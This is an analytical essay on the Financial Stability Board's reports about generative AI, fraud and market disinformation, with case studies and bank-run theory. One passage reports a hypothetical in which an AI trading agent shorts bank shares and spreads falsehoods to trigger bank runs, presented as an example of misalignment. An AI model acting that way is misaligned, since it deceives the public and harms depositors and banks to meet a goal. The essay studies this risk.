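# The Financial Stability Board on fraud and market disinformation made with generative AI

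## The FSB's reports of 2017 and 2024, and what changed between them

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, such as central banks and securities regulators, and the committees that set international standards for banks, insurers and markets. The Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of the world's largest economies, set it up in 2009 after the financial crisis. In November 2024 the FSB warned that generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, could increase financial fraud and help malicious people spread false information that sets off a market crash or a bank run. The FSB's 2017 report on AI dealt almost entirely with the systems that financial firms themselves were using.

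The FSB advises its own members and the G20. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), it assesses vulnerabilities in the global financial system, promotes the exchange of information among authorities, and reports on its progress to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Its members are authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, and standard setters such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. They make decisions by consensus.

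Nothing the FSB publishes is legally binding, so a warning about fake videos would not oblige any bank, regulator or social media company to act. Its charter disclaims any intention to create legal rights or obligations, and the articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted in Zurich let members withdraw from any decision that conflicts with their own legal frameworks. The FSB describes itself as a coordinating body that is not based on a treaty. Its influence comes from its membership, because the ministries, central banks and supervisors that agree on a policy also have the power to carry it out at home.

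### What counts as a threat to stability

The FSB (2021) gave its members a common vocabulary in a framework for monitoring the financial system, and it repeated the two central definitions in 2024. Financial stability is the capacity of the global financial system to withstand shocks without disruptions to lending and other financial functions severe enough to harm the real economy. A vulnerability is a property of the financial system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and may lead to disruption of the system when a shock occurs.

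Under these definitions, the size of a loss does not determine whether it matters for financial stability. Financial fraud, the deception of a person or institution for gain, usually has individual victims. A swindler who uses a deepfake (a synthetic voice, image or video that passes for a real person) to empty a pensioner's account does serious harm but leaves the financial system largely unaffected. Disinformation, false information spread deliberately, can affect the system more directly because it influences what many people believe at once.

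The two kinds of event that matter most here are flash crashes and bank runs. A flash crash is a very fast, steep fall in market prices, often followed by a quick recovery. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at the same time because each fears that the bank will be unable to pay. A bank lends out or invests most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay everyone at once, and withdrawals driven by fear can cause it to fail.

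Under the FSB's definitions, a fake photograph of a queue outside a bank is a shock, and the vulnerability is whatever lets the photograph do damage, such as the bank's dependence on deposits that customers can move within minutes. The FSB departs from these definitions when it lists fraud and disinformation as vulnerabilities in their own right. This usage is defensible on the second feature, since cheap tools for making convincing fakes may make such shocks more likely.

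### The 2017 report

A team drawn mostly from central banks and regulators wrote the FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). They held two workshops, in San Francisco and Basel, with financial institutions, AI firms and large technology companies. They wrote mainly about how financial institutions use AI, with some attention to how supervisors use it. They defined machine learning as a way of solving problems with algorithms that improve automatically through experience, with little or no human intervention. They treated it as a tool for optimisation, prediction and classification, in tasks such as scoring borrowers, pricing insurance, finding trading signals and timing a large sale to move the price as little as possible. They also discussed software that produced language, in the form of customer-service chatbots, but most of those could do little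 more than report a balance or answer a simple question.

Data on this were scarce, and the FSB called its report "a horizon-scanning piece". One industry contact told the FSB that funds relying purely on AI and machine learning managed about $10 billion, at a time when mutual funds worldwide held more than $40 trillion.

The FSB worried about stability mostly because firms might come to resemble or depend on one another. If many firms relied on the same few outside suppliers of AI, the insolvency or breakdown of one supplier could disrupt them all at once. Traders with similar models might buy and sell together and so amplify a shock, although the FSB had seen no evidence of that yet. Many of the models were too opaque for a bank or its supervisor to interpret, and they had been trained on data from a period of low volatility, so it was unclear how they would behave in a crisis. New sources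 of data could also link previously unconnected firms and markets. If an important group of institutions used the same data and strategies, a shock to those data could affect hundreds of legally separate firms as if they were a single firm.

In nearly all of these scenarios the harm is accidental. Fraud appears mainly as something that machine learning detects. Financial firms used it in "know your customer" checks, which establish who a client is, to compare the images in identity documents and decide which applicants needed closer scrutiny. The Monetary Authority of Singapore was exploring its use to pick out the serious cases among reports of suspicious transactions, many of which are false alarms. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission ran text analysis over investment managers' filings, and estimated that their techniques were five times better than chance at finding language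 that merited a referral to enforcement. The press release from the FSB (2017) also mentioned fraud only as something to detect. By 2024 the FSB was listing fake IDs and synthetic voices and video among the ways to get around identity checks.

The 2017 report did consider deception. The passage closest to the later warning is in a short list of uses ahead of the main analysis, where the FSB wrote that trading tools that rely on past patterns are "susceptible to false information". Its example was a fraudulent tweet of April 2013 that announced two explosions at the White House. Trading algorithms reacted, and prices moved in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The FSB thought wider use of machine learning might make such episodes worse. It acknowledged in a footnote that people are also prone to error and manipulation, but added that automation could spread the effects faster and more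 widely.

Two other passages support this. In its discussion of markets, the FSB raised the possibility that insiders or cybercriminals could manipulate prices by exploiting the predictable behaviour of automated trading strategies. Such an attack depends on knowing how an algorithm will respond and need not involve false information. In its discussion of supervisors' tools, the FSB described an unfinished Bank of Italy study that used the sentiment of Twitter posts as a proxy for retail depositors' changing trust in banks. The researchers used the indicator to challenge the predictions of a model of banks' retail funding and to look for threats to stability from growing public distrust. This approach assumes that what people post online is related to whether they leave their money in the bank. The FSB did not discuss what would happen if someone forged the posts.

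The 2017 report mentions false news, market manipulation and the use of social media as a measure of confidence in banks. It does not mention synthetic content or deepfakes, and it includes no case in which AI produces the falsehood; in the White House episode, algorithms only received it. The report's summary, chapter on system-wide effects and conclusions all omit the point about false information.

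### Where the 2024 report puts fraud and disinformation

Between the two reports, the technology changed more than the incentives of the firms that bought it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, let people use a computer through ordinary language instead of code. The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites this ease of use as a reason to expect financial firms to adopt the technology quickly. Ease of use helps criminals just as much, and from the introduction onwards the report describes both financial institutions and "malicious actors" as users of AI.

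Most of the 2024 report still continues the work of 2017. Four vulnerabilities "stand out", in the FSB's phrase, for their potential to increase systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the financial system as a whole:

- dependence on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud computing and ready-trained models;
- market correlations, where firms use the same models and data and so act alike;
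- cyber attacks, which AI could make more frequent and more damaging;
- model risk, together with poor data and weak governance inside firms.

All of these risks except cyber risk have clear precursors in the 2017 report. There, cybersecurity appeared largely as something for firms to check when they adopted AI, or as a task AI could help with. By 2024, attackers' use of AI was a large part of the case for concern about cyber risk.

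Fraud and disinformation come after these four, under the heading "Other vulnerabilities", alongside misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not work as intended or in line with legal and regulatory standards. In its press release the FSB (2024) kept the same order and introduced fraud and disinformation with "In addition". The FSB was surer about fraud than about disinformation. It wrote that criminals were already using generative AI for fraud, which was rising in many countries anyway. That harm might never threaten the financial system. The FSB wrote only that generative AI *could* enable disinformation campaigns that cause flash crashes or bank runs, a threat to the system that remained largely hypothetical.

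The ranking is less firm than the headings suggest. The FSB grouped fraud with cybersecurity in both its overview of the risks ("cybersecurity and cyber fraud") and its conclusion ("cybersecurity and fraud"), which left disinformation among the "emerging" vulnerabilities. It also listed business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, under both cyber and fraud. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel, sorted the material differently. Its summary of the report for supervisors, *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists disinformation campaigns under both cyber and "other factors".

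The FSB gave no scores or method for the order, so its reasons can only be inferred. Its definitions suggest a plausible reason, which is that most fraud harms only its victim, while the evidence that disinformation might do wider harm was slight. Cyber risk has kept its high place since. In August 2026, the FSB's chair cautioned the G20 about the most advanced AI models (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He described their cyber risk as the "most immediate concern", as Martin reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026).

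The table compares the 2017 analysis with the part of the 2024 report on fraud and disinformation. The later report mostly extends the earlier analysis of suppliers, correlations and opaque models.

| | 2017 report | 2024 report, on fraud and disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the AI | Banks, insurers, funds and their supervisors | Fraudsters and other malicious actors; firms and authorities also use AI for defence |
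| What the AI does | Predicts, classifies and optimises | Produces convincing text, voices, images and video |
| Who is harmed | Firms that rely on the AI, their customers, and markets | Customers and firms that fall for a fraud; investors and banks that a false story hits |
| How harm spreads | Common suppliers, similar models, shared data | From one victim to the next in fraud; through sudden selling or withdrawals in disinformation |
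| What evidence was available | Workshops, academic studies and industry estimates; few data on adoption | Reports of rising fraud, press accounts of scams, and one fake image that appeared to move share prices briefly in 2023 |

The two columns overlap in the row on how harm spreads. A false story does more damage when many firms respond to the same information in the same way, which is the correlation problem raised in 2017. In its discussion of correlations, the FSB noted that companies increasingly use semi-automated services to manage their cash, and that these deposits could react in real time to news about a bank. They would react just as quickly if the news were false.

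The recommendations suit the four leading vulnerabilities better than they suit fraud and disinformation made with generative AI. The FSB suggested that authorities close the gaps in their data on AI, assess whether existing rules cover the vulnerabilities it had identified, and build up their own skills. To improve the data, it proposed surveys of AI adoption, reporting by regulated firms, public disclosures, and more contact with AI developers and academics. Supervisors can use most of these sources to learn how a bank is using language models. But surveys and regulatory reports don't cover criminals, so supervisors have to learn about criminal use of AI largely from victims, investigators and the companies whose tools the criminals use.

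## The argument of the 2024 report: how fake content could cause fraud, crashes and bank runs

The FSB made its case about fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI in less than three pages of the 2024 report and left several steps unstated. The case consists of two chains of cause and effect, one for fraud and one for disinformation, and both start with someone using generative AI to make convincing fake content. In disinformation, the damage comes from what people do with their own money after seeing the fake. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) had already named malicious use, misinformation and misalignment as ways AI can undermine financial stability.

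### From a fake identity to a loss

A bank that never meets its customers has to identify them by a photographed passport, a face on a screen or a voice on the telephone. Generative AI can imitate all of these, and the FSB warned that criminals could also use it to deceive customers directly. Hsu (2024), then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks in the United States, said in his speech *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* that imitating a voice was already cheap and easy. He said the results could fool family, friends and biometric voice-recognition systems. Financial firms can also be victims, for instance when an insurer pays a false claim or an employee obeys an email forged to look like it came from a superior.

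The FSB wrote that the costs of preventing fraud and putting it right were rising for many firms. It took the argument little further, adding only that fraud using AI could have "non-trivial effects on certain aspects of financial systems", without naming the aspects.

AI also helps banks catch fraudsters, but the FSB gave two reasons to think that criminals would gain more from it in the short run. The first is that criminals adopt generative AI faster. A bank has to test a new tool and satisfy its supervisors before using it, while criminals can try it as soon as it is released. The second is that fakes are easier to make than to detect, because detection methods are still immature and hard to put into practice. False alarms are part of the difficulty. If a hypothetical bank screens a million calls a month and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, about 10,000 genuine customers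 will have trouble reaching their money, even if there are very few impostors.

The evidence that criminals adopt generative AI faster than banks is mostly about the banks' caution. The FSB relied on a US Treasury report and an industry council paper, which are much better sources on banks than on criminals. It made the same argument about speed when discussing cyber attacks, and there it also cited a survey of cybersecurity experts at central banks. Most of them expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for cybersecurity. The survey was not about fraud, but it is a reason to treat the criminals' advantage as only a plausible forecast. The FSB did not estimate how long the advantage would last.

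### From a false story to a crash or a run

Generative AI lets a malicious person produce large amounts of convincing disinformation, and social media carries it to investors and depositors. Some readers do not know enough about finance or AI to doubt what they see. Those who are fooled can sell shares or move money within minutes. The FSB thought investors would be most exposed when markets were already under stress.

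In a footnote, the FSB gave examples of what might set off a crisis: fake pictures of people queuing to withdraw their money, and deepfakes in which finance executives or public officials say something damaging about an institution or a market. Fake stories that aren't about finance could also do so, and the FSB gave the example of the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023.

A flash crash could begin when traders, or programs that trade on the news, sell in response to a fake story before anyone has checked it. Firms with similar models are likely to sell together, and the falling price may prompt others to sell as well. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to expose the fake. Buyers then have a reason to come back and the price can recover quickly, though investors who sold at the bottom keep their losses.

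A bank run is harder to undo because, by the time the content is exposed as fake, customers have withdrawn their money and the bank may have sold assets at a loss to pay them.

### Why a false rumour can cause a real run

The standard explanation of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). In its model, a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invests them in projects that pay well only if left to finish. This arrangement is useful to customers, who do not know when they will need their money, but it means the bank cannot pay everyone early.

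Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gave a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank's investments double in value if it holds them for two periods, but return only the original sum if it cashes them in after one. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments and the other $68 grows to $136. The 75 patient depositors share that $136, so they have no reason to withdraw early.

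Suppose instead that each depositor expects all the others to withdraw. The bank's assets are worth only $100 at that point, enough to pay 78 people, so anyone who waits will get nothing. In this example, withdrawing early becomes the better choice when a depositor expects more than about 56 of the 100 to withdraw. If depositors come to expect a run, they can therefore cause one, even though nothing has happened to the bank's investments.

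For this reason, Diamond and Dybvig held that the trigger for a run "need not be anything fundamental about the bank's condition". A false story is enough if depositors see it and think others have seen it too. Diamond also wrote that a newspaper story could cause a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might still expect everyone else to act on it.

The FSB is concerned about people who know too little about finance or AI, and better education would leave fewer of them fooled by a fake. But a depositor who recognises the fake still has reason to withdraw her money if she thinks other depositors will believe it. For the same reason, a bank's denial works best when everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

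The model also suggests that public fakes are the most dangerous. If someone used generative AI to send each depositor a different, personally tailored lie, the recipients would not know what anyone else had received. A picture that thousands of people have visibly shared gives depositors a much better reason to expect a run.

### How many depositors it takes

The number of people who must believe a false story before a bank is in trouble depends a great deal on who its depositors are. A hypothetical bank holds £10 billion from one million depositors, or £10,000 each, and has £2 billion in cash and other assets that it can sell at once. If a false story reaches 5% of the depositors and a fifth of those withdraw everything, 10,000 people take out £100 million, which the bank can easily pay.

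To exhaust the £2 billion, 200,000 depositors would have to withdraw their money. If, as before, a fifth of those who saw it acted on it, the story would have to reach all the bank's depositors. The first withdrawals might frighten others into withdrawing too, the effect Diamond and Dybvig described, but the bank would have some time to respond.

Suppose instead that half of the £10 billion belongs to 500 companies with £10 million each. Then 200 of those companies could withdraw the whole £2 billion. Someone who wanted to start a run would need to convince a few hundred finance directors, many of whom may know one another.

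Deposits at some real banks have been this concentrated. The Financial Stability Board's *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024), published three weeks before the AI report, covered the bank runs of 2022 and 2023. At Signature Bank in New York, which failed in March 2023, the 60 largest depositors held about 40% of the deposits.

The speed of withdrawals matters as much as concentration. The FSB surveyed its members about runs on more than 70 banks and found that in the typical run before March 2023, depositors withdrew about 1% of deposits a day. At that rate, the illustrative bank's £2 billion would last 20 working days. In the three fastest runs of March 2023, depositors withdrew 20% to 30% in a day, which would use up the illustrative bank's ready money on the first day.

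The automated services that companies use to manage their cash might make a bank run even faster. If the 200 companies in the example all used the same service, a forger would in effect have to deceive only one program. There is little evidence so far that this has happened. The FSB had hardly any data on the technology that depositors used in recent runs, and it cited research showing that large companies have been able to withdraw money electronically since the late 1970s.

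Companies can also check a rumour about a bank against the prices of its shares and bonds, which their treasurers watch for signs of trouble. This protects them against a crude fake, but less well against one that has already moved the share price.

Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors will get their money back if the bank fails. This weakens the most important step in a run, when customers withdraw because they expect others to. A customer whose £10,000 is insured has no reason to do so. But the guarantee has a limit, which in the United States is $250,000 per account holder at each bank, so it would do little for a company with £10 million. The banks that suffered runs in 2023 tended to rely unusually heavily on uninsured deposits, and in the United States most of the money withdrawn was uninsured.

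Central bank lending helps with the rest. If the bank in the example had arranged to borrow £3 billion against its loans, it could pay out £5 billion, just enough for all 500 companies to withdraw their deposits. Diamond and Dybvig considered such lending less dependable than insurance when a bank's assets are risky. Insurance is a binding promise, but a central bank may decide not to lend, and depositors who suspect it will refuse can still run.

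### What false rumours have done to banks

In the model, a false story can bring down a sound bank, but the best historical evidence suggests that this is rare in practice. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. They found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers had explicitly attributed to misinformation or confusion.

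Some of these runs had absurd causes. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at a bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a bank run.

About 11% of the runs started by false rumours ended in the bank's failure, whereas a run of any kind raised the probability of failure by 38 percentage points on average. No false-rumour run brought down a bank in the strongest third by financial health, and the banks that failed tended to be weak or fraudulent already. In 1924, a false rumour started a run on a bank in Clovis, New Mexico, whose assets all turned out to be doubtful. Its depositors recovered only 29% of their money. Banks that survived false rumours lost deposits worth about 5% of their assets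 but regained them within two years. The surrounding cities suffered no significant harm, since the money mostly went to other local banks.

Correia, Luck and Verner's review *Bank Failures* (2026) supports this view, finding that bank failures, with or without runs, almost always stem from weak finances. The Great Depression is a partial exception. According to Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, official records suggest that cash shortages played a larger part then, although examiners still judged the banks' assets to be poor.

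These findings weaken the FSB's warning, but they come from a time when bank runs were slower. Sound banks survived by borrowing from other banks, displaying piles of cash or temporarily refusing withdrawals while examiners checked their books. Those measures take time, and a bank losing a quarter of its deposits in a day has little. On the other hand, most of these banks had no deposit insurance, and many had no central bank to turn to. This record suggests that disinformation is most dangerous to a bank that is already weak, where it may determine when the bank fails and how disorderly the failure is.

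### An AI that spreads the story itself

In his June 2024 speech, Hsu described a scenario that, unlike the earlier examples, doesn't require a malicious person. Someone tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, to earn the highest possible return on shares. The agent studies market history and finds that the worst crashes go with bank runs, that runs go with bad news about banks, and that viral posts spread bad news. It therefore sells shares in a group of banks short, borrowing and selling them with the aim of buying them back at a lower price. Then it spreads information to start runs on those banks. Hsu called this scenario "uncomfortably plausible".

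The FSB repeated the scenario five months later, with the agent spreading falsehoods about a single bank, to illustrate misalignment. The agent does what its owner asked, but the owner failed to rule out lying, and it is hard to list every such limit in advance. As a more current example, the FSB cited research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. This research is stronger evidence that a program can find a harmful strategy nobody requested than that one would invent a rumour and persuade the public of it.

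The scenario could be profitable without a bank run. A short seller makes money if the share price falls for even an afternoon, so an agent might keep using the method even if it repeatedly failed to start a run. People can do all of this too. Hsu's larger worry was that AI makes it easier to disclaim responsibility. His example was Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully before a tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Hsu wanted banks to establish controls and accountability before they let AI move from supplying information to assisting staff, and again before they let it act alone. These controls would restrain a bank's own agents but not those of an anonymous speculator.

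### Objections to the argument

Most of what the FSB wrote about disinformation concerns what could happen. It cited OpenAI research showing that malicious groups already used generative AI in campaigns to influence opinion, and acknowledged that the effect on the public was unclear. A series of possible steps does not amount to a probable outcome. But the FSB's job is to look for weaknesses before a shock exposes them, and several of the steps are well documented separately. Depositors can move money very fast, some banks depend on a few large customers, and false rumours have started runs. This is a good enough reason to watch the threat, but a poor basis for expensive new rules, because the FSB did not estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

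Another fair objection is that fraud, however costly, may never threaten the financial system. Hsu said that the financial impact of such incidents had generally been "manageable", but he argued that more convincing fraud could make people distrust payments and banks in general. As evidence, he cited a survey in which many American consumers, especially younger ones, welcomed extra security steps in their financial apps. That could be a sign of spreading distrust, but it also suggests that customers will put up with some inconvenience and stay. A better reason for a stability authority to care about fraud may be that the same tools can be used for market disinformation. Someone who can imitate a chief executive well enough to obtain a payment can also make a video in which she appears to say that her bank is insolvent.

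The recommendations are the weakest part. None of the FSB's three proposals, on data, rules and supervisors' skills, specifically targets disinformation. The FSB thought data and privacy authorities might need to be involved, but its recommendations did not mention the social media companies that would carry a false story. Elsewhere in the report, it recommended better financial and AI literacy to protect against fraud.

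The most useful defences against a run do not depend on whether the rumour is true or who made it. The FSB had set out several of them in its October report on depositors. Banks could prepare to borrow quickly from the central bank, and supervisors could track uninsured and concentrated deposits. Banks and authorities could consider monitoring social media for early signs of trouble, and plan how to give the public a consistent message. The FSB also said that in a few of the recent runs no amount of ready money would have saved the bank, so supervisors had to deal with the underlying weaknesses first. The AI report cites the October report in a footnote about automated corporate deposits, but its recommendations include none of these measures.

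## Recorded cases of AI fraud and of false news that moved markets or depositors

When the Financial Stability Board wrote in 2024 that fraud was rising and that AI had helped, it cited two pages in a footnote, neither of which measured how much fraud involves AI. One was the World Economic Forum's *'Pig-butchering’ scams on the rise as technology amplifies financial fraud, INTERPOL warns* (2024), which summarises an assessment by the international police organisation. In a pig-butchering scam, the fraudster gradually wins the victim's trust before stealing from them, often through a bogus investment. INTERPOL judged that AI, cryptocurrencies and criminal software for hire had made such campaigns more professional, at little cost and without much technical skill. The article's figure of more than $1 trillion stolen in 2023 comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and covers scams of every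 kind.

The other page was a press release from the accountancy firm BDO, which reported that British fraud had doubled to £2.3 billion in 2023. BDO counts cases worth £50,000 or more that appear in the media. According to its full report, *FraudTrack 2024* (2024), more than half of the total came from two long-running cases: a bribery settlement by the gambling company Entain and a tax case against Bernie Ecclestone, the former head of Formula One. Neither involved generative AI. Without them, the total would have been close to the 2022 figure of £1.1 billion. The number of cases rose by 18%, but BDO treated AI mainly as a growing opportunity for fraudsters and did not count the cases that involved it.

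In the same series, BDO later recorded £550 million for 2024 and £5.5 billion for 2025. A single cryptocurrency laundering scheme accounted for £4.8 billion of the 2025 figure, so the yearly totals are weak evidence of a trend.

For cloned voices, the FSB cited a March 2023 Washington Post article about people who believed that a relative in distress was calling them. The article's figures, which appear in the Lifeboat Foundation's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023), came from the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2022 the commission received over 36,000 reports of swindlers posing as friends or family. About 5,100 of those frauds were by telephone, and they cost the victims $11 million. These totals cover all impostors, including those who simply put on a voice, so they show the scale of a type of fraud that voice cloning might make easier.

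### The Arup call and the first official count

The best-known deepfake fraud against a company took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup. An employee received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and Arup lost about HK$200 million ($25 million).

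Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing recordings. If so, the software overcame one person's well-founded suspicions without having to hold a conversation. Arup said afterwards that the loss had not affected its financial stability or operations, and under the FSB's definitions the fraud was a serious crime with no consequence for the financial system.

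Official statistics that separate out AI are very recent. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

Victims lost most of this money to investment scams, in which criminals used AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations or to make videos of celebrities and chief executives endorsing a scheme.

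| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share that mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |

The shares in the last column are rough, because the FBI sorted only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints by type. Even so, the frauds that get the most attention account for little of the money lost. Calls from a supposed relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, cost $30 million across 135 complaints in the year. Arup lost almost as much through one video call in Hong Kong.

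The FBI's count of AI-related complaints may include frauds that used no AI and miss others that did. A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, so the total could include someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" platform even if the swindlers used no AI. A victim who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages would have no reason to mention it. The FBI thinks that many investment victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Its 4% figure measures what victims noticed and reported, and the true share could be well above it.

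INTERPOL (2026) announced that fraud enhanced by AI was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but did not explain there how it had calculated the figure. In the FBI's data, investment complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $145,000, roughly a fifth more than the $118,000 average for all investment complaints. Both findings can be true, since AI may raise profits by cutting the cost of each attempt or by reaching more people, and the complaints do not measure either effect. But the complaints give little support to the idea that victims of AI fraud lose several times as much as other victims.

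Victims aged 60 and over bore 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, close to their 37% share of losses overall.

The FBI's figures for AI fraud cover only one year, so they can't yet show whether it is growing. But the bureau warns that it is growing fast, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Any rise in complaints will partly reflect greater awareness, because few people in early 2023 would have thought to blame AI for a convincing voice or email. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that banks were filing more suspicious activity reports describing deepfakes, but it published no totals. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, classified losses for 2024 by how criminals took the money and gave no separate total for AI.

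The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate, which has circulated since August 2026, adjusts the FBI's data for victims who never file complaints. The group's figures for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share of the losses is the same 4%.

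### Influence campaigns that few people noticed

The evidence on disinformation is thinner. The FSB relied on OpenAI's search for covert campaigns among users of its own models. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five campaigns that OpenAI shut down over three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. Their operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies for social media accounts, and debug code. The campaigns covered political subjects, including the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Gaza and the Indian elections, and OpenAI mentioned none against a bank or a market.

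None of the five campaigns found much of an audience. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of a campaign's impact, and none scored above 2, which means activity on several platforms that does not spread into genuine communities. The company explained that machine-written material, like any other material, still has to reach people. This complicates the FSB's argument that the main change is cheap and convincing content, because cheaper content helps a campaign less if distribution is the hard part.

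One technique deserves more attention from bank supervisors than the scores suggest. Some operators had the models write replies to their own posts to fake public interest. This gains a political campaign little if no real person joins in, but it might do more for a rumour about a bank, because depositors run when they think other depositors will. OpenAI could see only the campaigns that used its products and that it detected, and its findings date from May 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now.

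### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

The FSB's only example of AI-made content moving a market is from the morning of 22 May 2023. A picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread on Twitter with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. The Associated Press reconstructed what happened in a fact check republished by the Dumas Clarion, a local newspaper. RT, the Russian state-backed broadcaster, repeated the claim to more than three million followers, and an account with Twitter's blue verification mark that falsely suggested a connection with Bloomberg News repeated it too. The picture circulated widely among investors, including on websites popular with day traders.

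The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped about 0.3%. The prices of gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, briefly rose. The fire department of Arlington County, where the Pentagon stands, then posted that there was no explosion or danger. RT deleted its post, and shares recovered. The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023).

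The picture probably moved the market, but by far too little to be a flash crash. The fall was 0.3%, and American exchanges halt all trading only after the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. The timing fits this explanation, and gold and bonds moved as one would expect in a security scare. But a 0.3% move is ordinary for a morning's trading, and investors were already nervous that the US government might default on its debt. Accounts of the timing also differ a little. The Associated Press reported that the image spread widely just after the market opened at 9:30, while the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) placed the low point just past 10. The fact-checking site Snopes cited a fall of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user's tweet, and said only that the image "may have caused" the dip. The FSB wrote that it "appeared to have affected" share prices.

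AI probably made the picture, but that is also uncertain. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the grass and the concrete faded into each other, that the fence was irregular and that the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that the fence merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody had posted as a first-hand witness, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. These details are good evidence that the picture is fake, but weaker evidence that AI made it. The Associated Press identified neither the maker nor a motive, which may have been to move the market or to get attention.

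The quality of the forgery seems to have mattered less than who shared it, since trading programs can act on a headline without examining the picture. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a newsletter for investors, told the Associated Press that much of the market movement came from programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds.

Two episodes that did not involve AI support this reading. The false tweet of April 2013 about explosions at the White House, which the FSB discussed in 2017, was a single line of text. Hackers posted it from the Associated Press's own account, and the S&P 500 lost almost 1% within minutes. In April 2025, while share prices were falling steeply over new American tariffs, social media accounts and then news channels carried a false headline that the president was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 swung from a heavy loss to a gain of more than 3%, then fell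 back when the White House denied the story. Someone had apparently misread a television interview. Both episodes moved prices more than the Pentagon picture did, because traders trusted the source or badly wanted the news. The second also supports the FSB's point that markets are most exposed when they are already under stress.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a run on true information

Silicon Valley Bank is the usual example in discussions of online rumours and banks. On 8 March 2023 the bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Venture capitalists urged the companies they had backed to withdraw their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning. Regulators closed the bank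 on 10 March.

The bank's losses were real. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds had lost much of their value as rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. A customer who read the alarming messages and moved her company's money had understood the situation correctly. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast depositors can act on a message, but it doesn't show that a false message would have worked. If the losses had been invented, the bank could have published its accounts, and other banks would have had a reason to lend to it.

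In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues compared tweets about American banks with the banks' share prices. Banks discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their market value during it, even after the researchers accounted for losses on securities and for uninsured deposits. The effect was greatest at banks that were weak on those two measures. During the crisis, an hour of heavier discussion of a bank predicted a fall in its shares, and negative tweets had a stronger effect when they came from members of the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

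This study is the best evidence that social media can make a bank run worse, but it mostly tracks share prices, which can move for reasons other than withdrawals. More importantly, the tweets were largely about genuine problems, and the researchers did not test the effect of false ones. The strong effect at weak banks suggests that talk on Twitter amplified fears that had a basis.

### Runs that began with a rumour

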